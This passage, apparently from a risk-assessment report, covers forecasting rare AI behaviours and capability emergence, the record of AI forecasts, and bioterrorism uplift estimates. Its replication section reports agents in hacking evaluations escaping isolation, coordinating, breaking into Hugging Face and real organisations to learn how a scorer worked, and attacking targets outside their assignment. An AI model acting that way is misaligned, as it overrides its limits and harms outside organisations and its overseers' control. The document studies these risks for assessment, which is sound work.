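A developer may test a model on hundreds or thousands of questions and then release it to users who send billions of queries a day. If the model does something dangerous once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of catching it, but a billion queries would produce about a thousand cases. The capability has already emerged in such a model, and forecasters have to estimate from a small test how often it will appear.

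*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a method that extracts more information from each query. A single answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time. Because the same query can produce different answers, each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour. Many queries that a model appears to refuse have a small elicitation probability above zero, and most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

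The method then extends the pattern among those highest values. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold, as the statistics of extreme values would lead one to expect. As an invented example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%:

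| Size of the query set (n) | −ln p | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2% |

In practice, the line was fitted to the ten highest values in the test set. A developer who saw no failure in 1,000 queries could thus learn that a larger set would probably contain a query that causes the failure one time in fifty.

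The researchers tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. In their wider set of tests of the worst query, the figure was 72% and the average error was about 50-fold, so a minority of the forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten, though most of the probabilities were tiny. Underestimates give false comfort, and the method made them only 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler statistical method.

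The method was also tested on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, including a model moving its own weights elsewhere, which is close to the first stage of replication. These forecasts were more accurate, with an average error of about five percentage points. But choosing an answer on a questionnaire doesn't show that a model could copy 100 gigabytes of weights past a security team.

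Three limits affect how an assessor can use these results. The largest extrapolation was to 1,000 times as many queries, but a popular model may receive a million times as many as a test. Jones and colleagues assumed that later queries resemble the test queries, although real attackers adapt. And in most experiments they measured the probability of one prewritten harmful answer, because that takes little computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) criticises this shortcut and proposes sampling answers in a way that makes harmful ones more common, then correcting the count for that bias.

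Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a more direct approach at OpenAI. They had a new model write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model, then counted the misbehaviour. Their forecasts were mostly within two to five times the rate they observed after release. The worst forecast was 21 times too low. They predicted 1.7 cases of a behaviour they call calculator hacking per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. The smallest rate they expected to detect was about 0.003%, which would be 30,000 cases a day at a billion replies a day. The method therefore suits common faults much better than the rare events that matter for weapons.

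Engineers estimate the probability of a very rare failure by splitting it into a series of more likely steps. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied this method to chatbots. They took the most severe tenth of the replies, searched near the prompts that produced them, took the most severe tenth of the new replies, and so on. If 20% of the third group of replies count as failures, the probability is 10% × 10% × 20%, or 0.2%. They needed as few as 200 queries. So far they have used the method only for runaway and repetitive replies, and they state that the figures depend on artificial prompts and do not estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

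For weapons uplift, the relevant queries are those that would-be attackers send. These are a tiny fraction of the total, but attackers try repeatedly and share what works. For unprompted replication, every session in which a model can use a computer may count. The same elicitation probability could therefore lead to very different likelihoods for the two hazards.

### Can a precursor forecast emergence?

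The evidence so far suggests that forecasters should expect surprises. Howe (2026) argues the opposite in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, at least for one capability in small models. The paper has a single author, who ran the study on one consumer graphics card, but its design is stricter than most.

Induction is the capability to complete a pattern that has appeared earlier in a text. If "Mrs Dalloway" appears in a text, a model with this capability will predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears. A component called an induction head performs induction, and it usually forms rather suddenly during training. A simpler component, the previous-token head, forms earlier and passes information from each word to the next. Howe used the formation of the induction head as the event and the appearance of the previous-token head as the warning sign.

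Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, varying only their random starting values, and induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the training run, and predicted the order in which the models would acquire induction almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it was detecting induction as it appeared. Howe then froze the alarm rule and applied it to new runs. Its forecast intervals contained the step at which induction appeared in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

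The most valuable part of the design is its negative controls, models that could not learn induction because Howe had removed all repetition from their training text or given them only one layer. Any alarm in these models is false. In the original language, the simple alarm never sounded in them. Howe then designed a language to trigger false alarms by making the previous-token head useful even without induction, and the simple alarm sounded in all 10 control models. An alarm that also required the first behavioural signs of copying gave no false alarms and a median warning of 1,900 steps.

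The properly combined alarm raised no false alarms in the 33 negative controls. By the rule of three, that is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 9%, and only for models that resemble these. The warning time was not fixed, since halving the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, more than doubled the time between the alarm and the event. Howe replaced the fixed warning time with a ratio, in which the event comes at about 1.19 times the time of the alarm, and this held in all 5 new runs. In a related experiment, a monitor that Howe had tuned to avoid false alarms lost its warning time when the training method changed, and AI companies change their training methods all the time.

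Howe has shown that at least one abrupt capability has a measurable forerunner, but that is a long way from forecasting weapons uplift. Howe forecasts when induction will appear within a training run that has already started, and 15% of a three-month run is about two weeks. An assessor who needs the chance of emergence by 2029 is asking about models that nobody has designed. The alarm also depends on knowing which component comes first, and Howe acknowledges that nobody knows this for most of the capabilities that cause concern. Identifying those components requires mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that its methods have lagged behind the growth in what models can do.

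Weapons uplift is also a poor fit for this kind of alarm, because it depends on a novice and a laboratory, which are outside the network. Replication fits somewhat better because the model performs every part of it, but it combines many skills, whereas induction is a single skill.

The trap language may be the closest analogy to weapons work. The likely precursors of uplift, such as skill at troubleshooting virology experiments, are useful to honest scientists, so developers have every reason to train them whether or not a model could ever guide a novice through a synthesis. An alarm based on those skills alone would probably go off for model after model, as it did for Howe's ten. Companies could test for this now by training small models without the material that a dangerous ability would need and checking whether the proposed precursor still appears, which Howe considers the work's most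 practical lesson. If it does appear, passing the precursor test is weak evidence of uplift.

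## How forecasts of AI capabilities have turned out

Forecasters have published predictions of AI test scores since at least 2021, and enough outcomes are now known to show how far an assessor can trust a forecast of emergence. An assessor should score a forecast as it stood when the outcome was still years away. For example, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021) is a question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. MATH is a set of mathematics contest problems. The page shows a median forecast of 95.05%, close to the result of 94.8%, but the question stayed open until 1 January 2025, the day it resolved, so the last forecasters could look up the best published score.

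### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for the MATH test through Hypermind, a prediction platform. The best model then scored 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 21% in 2023 and 52% in 2025. Models reached 69.6% by mid-2023, passing the 2025 forecast about two years early. Steinhardt acknowledges in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that he also underestimated progress. Metaculus users later slightly overestimated it. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, their median for 2023 was 76.3%, and the actual score fell just below the middle half of their predictions.

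The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in 2022. It recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. They spent four months trying to persuade one another and stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Institute gives the probability that each group had put on what then happened:

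| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score that models reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from high school to postgraduate level | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but they still gave the gold medal less than a 10% chance. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening. They were not independent, because language models improved faster across the board than most people expected, so the errors in the table are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

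The same forecasters were too optimistic about clean technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. So their underestimates of AI progress did not come from a general habit of underrating new technology.

By March 2025, 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* gave a median date of November that year, much earlier than the 2022 forecasts. Their question was narrower, since it required a model the public could use.

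The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them how well the best model would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test built from programming contests. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

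According to a reader's comment under that article, the set had 15 problems, of which the best models had solved one each at the time of the survey, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' median forecast for 2026 therefore amounted to about two problems. Solving five of 15 gives a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 62% for the true success rate. The experts forecast too low a score, but the test is too small to show how badly they misjudged the models' ability.

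### Forecasts one year ahead

Predictions over a single year have a better record. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares their answers with the results.

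| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
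| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

Pooled over the five tests, 81% of the participants' ranges contained the outcome, which is almost exactly the right share. They did much worse on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their median forecast was $16 billion, the actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of their ranges contained it. Forecasters who are well calibrated on test scores could be similarly overconfident about harm, which, like revenue, occurs outside the tests.

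The AI Digest's sample was not neutral: it recruited mainly through X and its newsletter, most participants were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That half forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as the other participants. The FrontierMath result overstates the group's accuracy. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual score before OpenAI announced its o3 model and around 10% above it afterwards, so the two errors probably cancelled out.

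### Forecasts that were too fast

Among the survey's five benchmarks, the median forecast was clearly too high only for SWE-bench Verified, and flaws in that benchmark may be partly responsible. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of its problems had errors and doubted that these had held scores down. But in February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole set, so the highest score a model could get without cheating would be about 84%.

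*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming and then AI research, and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Progress has been slower than it predicted on more than one test. The group's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each quantity moved relative to the prediction, with 1 meaning on schedule. The aggregate was about 0.65, so a change that the scenario expected to take a year would take about 18 months.

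Some components were far from that average. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. The length of coding task that models complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by one version of the group's forecasting model, and at 0.66 times the pace in the graph the group originally published, which contained an error.

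The 65% aggregate also depends on choices the group made about its own work. The group averaged over categories because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that this grade is low mostly because the group revised its estimate of the speed-up that already existed in early 2025. The 65% therefore partly reflects that revision.

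Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding had moved to 2029, and Lifland's had moved to the early 2030s.

Bolder predictions did worse. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several, including Elon Musk's that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 (marked "mostly false"). The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have artificial general intelligence by the end of 2025. He defined this as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could. That made his prediction easy to check, and it turned out to be false.

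### Forecasts of dangerous capabilities

Almost all of these outcomes concern benchmarks. The 2025 survey came closer to dangerous capabilities by asking whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecasts were a 60% chance that hacking would rise from low to medium, 65% that autonomy would rise by the same amount, and 30% that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk would rise from medium to high. All three happened. The autonomy category covers abilities such as self-improvement and avoiding shutdown, so it is only distantly related to autonomous replication.

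The 30% is the most relevant figure for weapons uplift. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much models could help people without expertise, and notes that a study of biological risk had found the same error among superforecasters and biologists. That may be right, but the participants had to predict a decision by OpenAI. Developers have raised safeguards because they could not rule out a capability, as METR pointed out about ChatGPT Agent, so a forecaster can be right about a company's models but wrong about how cautious it will be. Some participants did misjudge OpenAI, expecting it to avoid reporting a rise.

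Hacking is the clearest case of AI progressing faster than forecast, because independent tests exist. The survey's median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. The AI Security Institute found that in 2025 models began completing hacking tasks that typically need more than ten years of experience, whereas in 2023 they had managed only tasks for people with less than a year of experience.

### Experts, superforecasters and trend lines

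The Forecasting Research Institute found that, across all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat trend extrapolation.

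The rule of always forecasting no change did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. This record is of little help in assessing hazards that depend on an undemonstrated capability, because following the rule means forecasting every year that the capability will remain absent, which is correct until the year it appears.

Forecasts from trend lines have a different weakness. They depend on an assumption about elicitation, meaning how hard people will work to get the most out of the models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares six extrapolation methods, checked against 38 existing models. The best method first predicted a model's general ability from its release date, then converted that into a score on a particular test. For SWE-bench Verified in early 2026, it forecast 55% with little elicitation and 85% with more,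 a difference of 30 points. The outcome at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, which was closer to the 85% forecast than to the human median of 88%.

### How far to widen an emergence estimate

Benchmark forecasts can be checked within months, when someone publishes a score, but no comparable score will settle whether a model can guide a novice to a working weapon. Of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions, 134 were still open when the Institute published its analysis, and the next group resolves in 2030. Participants who did well on the short-term questions did not lean toward any particular view of the long-term risks, so the results so far can't be used to decide whose view to prefer.

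When the probabilities are small, we may learn little about who forecast better even after a question resolves. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that its median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If no such catastrophe happens by then, the evidence will favour a forecaster who said 0.08% over one who said 1% by a factor of less than 1.01.

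The record supports a rough rule for emergence dates more than a year away, which is to keep the median wait, halve the early end of the range, and multiply the late end by 1.5. The halving comes from the 2021 forecasters, who expected models to take about four years to reach a MATH score that the models passed within two. The factor of 1.5 comes from *AI 2027*, because actual progress ran at about 65% of the pace it predicted.

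In the earlier example, the rule changes the provider's percentiles from 6, 18 and 54 months to 3, 18 and 81 months. With the same type of distribution on each side of the median, the chance of emergence within six months rises from 10% to 22%, and the chance within three years falls from 79% to 72%. The widening matters most for decisions due soon, such as whether to start building a safeguard now.

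The rule is weak because each factor rests on a single case, picked with hindsight. The coding panel would justify a much larger factor at the early end. Both cases also concern measured abilities, and nobody knows whether forecasts of weapons uplift err by similar amounts. Forecasters may have already learned from these misses. The 2025 participants' ranges for test scores were about right, so widening them would have made them worse.

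## Estimating harm once the capability exists

The harm that would follow if a model gained the capability depends partly on people, laboratories and defences that already exist, so an assessor can study much of it in advance. Past attempts to cause similar harm provide base rates. Researchers can also simulate the missing capability by having a person do what the model would do.

Researchers can estimate how much a future model could help novices with a harmless laboratory task by having a human expert stand in for the model. Some novices get an expert who answers typed questions, and the others get only the internet. If 30% of the novices with an expert finish the task and 5% of the others do, a model as useful as that expert would raise the success rate by about 25 percentage points. Software designers call this a Wizard of Oz experiment and use it to test products they have not built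 yet.

The model that eventually appears may give better or worse advice than the expert. It can answer at any hour on any subject, whereas an expert knows one field well and gets tired. But someone with years of laboratory work will often notice that a novice has asked the wrong question, and a model may not. Testing experts of several skill levels would show how much novices improve as the advice gets better.

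### From would-be attackers to a yearly rate

The timed formula for harm needs λ, the yearly rate of added harm once the capability exists. For deliberate misuse, an assessor can build it from six inputs:

λ = n × a × (g × s₁ − s₀) × e

Here n is the number of serious attempts a year without the capability, and a is the share of would-be attackers who get past safeguards and gain access to a model that has it. An attempt succeeds with probability s₀ without the model's help and s₁ with it. An easier method may attract more people, so g is the factor by which attempts grow among those with access. Finally, e is the chance that a successful attempt causes harm of the stated size.

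Suppose there are two attempts a year, 60% of would-be attackers gain access, the model raises their chance of success from 1% to 6%, and one success in five causes a large epidemic. The added rate of large epidemics is 1.2% a year if no more people try than before, and 2.6% if twice as many people try.

Luca Righetti estimates inputs like these in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He considers lone attackers or groups of up to five, and an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Where the table below gives two figures, the higher one applies if AI systems reach his threshold, which includes the 10-point rise in graduates' ability to synthesise a pathogen.

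| Input | Laboratory biologists with a PhD | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could succeed in a laboratory | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Share of those who would also succeed outside it | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People per million who try each year | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |
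| Yearly chance of a successful attempt (product) | 0.6%, rising to 1.2% | 0.16%, rising to 3.4% | 0.05%, rising to 1.0% |

The products in the last row add up to 0.8% a year now and 5.7% if AI systems reach the threshold. Righetti gives each successful attempt a 20% chance of causing an epidemic of the stated size, so the yearly risk rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. His published figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, differ slightly because they come from 100,000 simulations that draw each input from a range. His tables describe the 67% and 26% as the share who are caught or stopped, but the calculation only works if they are the share who succeed. Measured per year, the increase moves the hazard from "occasional" to "probable" on the Department of Defense's scale.

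Only about a third of that increase comes from the uplift that defines the threshold. If graduates' success in the laboratory rises from 1% to 11% and nothing else changes, the risk goes from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that AI would help PhDs and people without degrees, which raises the risk to 0.69%. His assumption that twice as many people without a PhD would try raises it to 1.1%. A trial could measure the graduates' uplift, but the other two assumptions are judgements, so a regulator who uses the final figure is relying mostly on those judgements.

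The share of people who try is the hardest input to estimate. Righetti drew on about two public cases, over 30 years, of graduates who might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could have, which suggests a rate of 0.01 per million people a year. Assassination attempts on US presidents suggest about 0.1, and some experts and forecasters gave answers as high as 100. Righetti's choice of 0.03 implies about 18 serious attempts by graduates worldwide every 30 years, so he must believe that most attempts never become public. That is plausible, because some of the specialists he interviewed thought the United States has more than 10 incidents a year involving the poison ricin, while public records contain about 0.3.

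How long attackers persist also matters. Righetti estimates that 32% of those who put in a month of effort would continue for three months and 8% for a year, but that those who continue longest are by far the most likely to succeed. A model that only helps people who would have worked for a year anyway would therefore help few attackers. To add much risk, it would have to help novices succeed within three to six months.

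Righetti's 90% ranges are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% at present and from 0.15% to 12.75% with the capability. His central figures are medians. An assessor who needs a single probability should instead use the mean of the simulated values, which is higher because a few values are very large. If the values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the means are about 0.35% at present and 2.6% with the capability.

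Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's estimates and gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. The web page for *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents those figures, which are lower than his own, as his conclusion.

### What experts thought a virology score would mean

Righetti's estimate assumes no new safeguards, which amounts to setting *a* at 100%. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 2025 study, gives an idea of how much safeguards might help. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how that chance would change in 13 scenarios, each with a different AI capability.

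The median expert put the baseline at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median was 1.25%. In that same scenario, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting around their models' refusals and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By these figures, the safeguards would remove about 90% of the added risk.

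An assessor shouldn't apply that 90% to a hazard statement that covers any model. In one version of the scenario, the experts also assumed that developers of leading models would have to keep their weights private. Neither measure affects open-weight models that already circulate without refusals. Screening by DNA suppliers would still help, because an attacker would face it whichever model they used.

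Most participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If the experts' conditional estimates were right, the yearly risk for 2028 was therefore near 1.5%. But the Institute surveyed 77 different forecasters later in 2025, and their median for a similar event was still 0.3%. Some of them may not have known about o3's result. Others may have thought that answering questions about experiments was a poor guide to whether a model could help a novice carry them out, and a laboratory trial soon gave that view some support.

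### Novices in a real laboratory

Public research on AI and biological risk had mostly explored theoretical threat models, as *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes, or tested people on written plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people on laboratory work with real equipment. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

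Participants received goals but no instructions. The tasks were harmless but together imitated stages in making a virus, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four of the 77 participants with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of those rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models may have cut novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

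Other measurements slightly favoured AI. Participants with AI did better on four of the five tasks and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the main result because they added the analysis after seeing how few participants had finished. The trial was also too small. They had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

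The trial's rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 7, so even its upper end is below Righetti's threshold of a 10-point rise. The comparison is loose, because his threshold covers a complete job over three months and the trial covered separate tasks over eight weeks. Even if AI multiplied novices' success by 2.62, Righetti's inputs would raise the yearly risk only from 0.16% to 0.23%, because trained biologists account for about three-quarters of his baseline.

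These results come from mid-2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, with GPT-5 becoming available on day 28. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. The participants were not expert users of AI. They had four hours of training, 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. It measures s₁ for models that probably lacked the dangerous capability. A third group advised by human experts would have shown what the same novices could do with better advice.

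The trial also tested the people who estimate such inputs. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median forecast among 77 forecasters was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest to the trial's results, at 8% and 16%, and virologists did worst, at 30% and 40%. This contradicts the usual assumption that people should estimate the inputs closest to their own field. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, though 17 virologists is a small sample.

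After learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters gave a median of 0.7%. By these estimates, a fivefold uplift would roughly double the risk from the initial 0.3%. Righetti's inputs give a similar increase. Multiplying the success rate of everyone without a PhD by five, with no change in how many try, raises his estimate from 0.16% to 0.33%.

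### Attackers choose and adapt

Downes and Hobbs' objection to Bunn's chain, that terrorists are not machine parts with fixed failure rates, applies to these estimates too. The US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment faced a similar objection. It used event trees, diagrams that assign a probability to each step leading to an attack. In the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a committee of outside experts criticised the assessment's mathematical mistakes, needless complexity and model of terrorists' behaviour. The committee's chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* concludes that event trees are insufficient on their own because terrorists are intelligent adversaries who make decisions.

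The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made a related objection in 2008 to a formula then common in American counter-terrorism, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the chance that attackers try, vulnerability is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and consequence is the size of the harm. Cox argued that attackers consider vulnerability and consequence when deciding what to try, so an analyst cannot estimate threat separately and multiply it in.

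Suppose ten AI models could help an attacker. The safeguards on nine of them each stop 95% of attackers, and those on the tenth stop 20%. An attacker who picks a model at random gets through 12.5% of the time, while one who compares them uses the tenth and gets through 80% of the time. For a hazard that covers any model, the assessor should therefore set *a* based on the weakest model that attackers can find.

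Attackers may also change what they attempt once the capability exists. Righetti allows for this by doubling the number of people without a PhD who try. If that number rose tenfold, his inputs would give a risk of 4.7% a year instead of 1.1%. But the way attackers adapt can also lower the estimate. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* raises the question of whether a typical American mass shooter, who has no special expertise, would choose a biological weapon over a gun. The former Boko Haram members who used AI to make deadlier bombs were improving a weapon they already had. An assessor who counts every violent person with access to a capable model as a potential bioterrorist will overestimate the risk.

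Defenders of probability models have several replies. Barry Ezell, Steven Bennett and colleagues argued in 2010 that terrorism risk analysis was too new for any single method to be enough, which leaves room for event trees alongside other tools. Game theory, the main alternative, predicts an attacker's choices from their goals and knowledge, which for a lone stranger are at least as hard to estimate as an attack probability. Many terrorists also plan poorly, so a model that assumes a perfectly rational attacker would have errors of its own.

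The objection is strongest when someone uses a fixed attack probability to decide which defence to buy, because attackers may then move to whatever the defence leaves open. It matters less for a likelihood rating that assumes present safeguards, but the assessor should still estimate g explicitly, try several values and report how much the result changes.

### A model's own conduct

For autonomous replication, λ also includes the term for unprompted copying. The assessor has to estimate how often agents act on real systems without permission, how often such an act would include self-copying if the model could do it, and how often the copies would cause the stated harm. Several incidents in 2026 provide evidence about the first rate.

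Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three Anthropic models broke into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, and one model's malicious software ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic hacking incident in September. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

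Excluding the probing, there were five disclosed hacking incidents between April and September, or about ten a year. That is a poor forecast of the future rate. Companies disclosed some incidents months after they happened and may have missed others, so the true number could be higher. But all three of the Anthropic breaches disclosed in July happened in misconfigured evaluations, and the company has since found that shared mistake, so it may not recur. The number of agents is growing quickly, while developers have tightened their controls. Nobody outside the companies knows how many agent sessions took place without an incident, so an assessor cannot calculate a rate per session either.

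The 700 agents at Hugging Face should count as one event. They were in contact with one another, so their decisions were not independent, and treating each agent as a separate trial would give a badly wrong estimate. This makes replication more worrying, because copies of one model that can communicate may all do the same thing at once.

These agents exceeded the limits of a hacking exercise, which is different from an office assistant deciding on its own to break into a company. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. They had no evident wish to survive or spread. A model could copy itself for an equally ordinary reason, so an assessor can give unprompted replication a probability above zero without believing that models want to survive.

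The incidents are less informative about harm. None of the five is reported to have killed anyone or caused a billion-dollar loss, but with so few incidents, the chance of severe harm per incident could still be as high as 45% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The speed of the response may be more useful. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and replicating copies could spread a long way in a week. However, Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, and defenders may react faster to something that is still spreading.

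Simulations can help estimate how often a model would copy itself if it could. The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its hacking safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same approach could work for replication even before any model can replicate unaided. Researchers could supply the missing ability as a ready-made tool in an isolated network, set tasks that more computers would speed up, and count how often a model uses the tool without being asked.

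Suppose agents commit ten unauthorised acts a year, 2% of those acts would include self-copying once a model can do it, and 5% of the self-copying cases would cause the stated harm. The capability would then add about a 1% chance of that harm each year. Only the first figure has any support from real events, though the simulations could provide a rough value for the second. Models may recognise a simulation, so the assessor should be wary of a low count of self-copying.

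## How earlier unprecedented hazards were judged

Physicists, engineers and microbiologists have all had to judge the likelihood of events that had never happened, and enough time has passed to check some of their judgements. Their cases also show that the estimates described so far leave out model error. A calculated probability assumes that the reasoning behind it is right, so an assessor also has to allow for the possibility that the reasoning is wrong.

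### Fermi and the chain reaction

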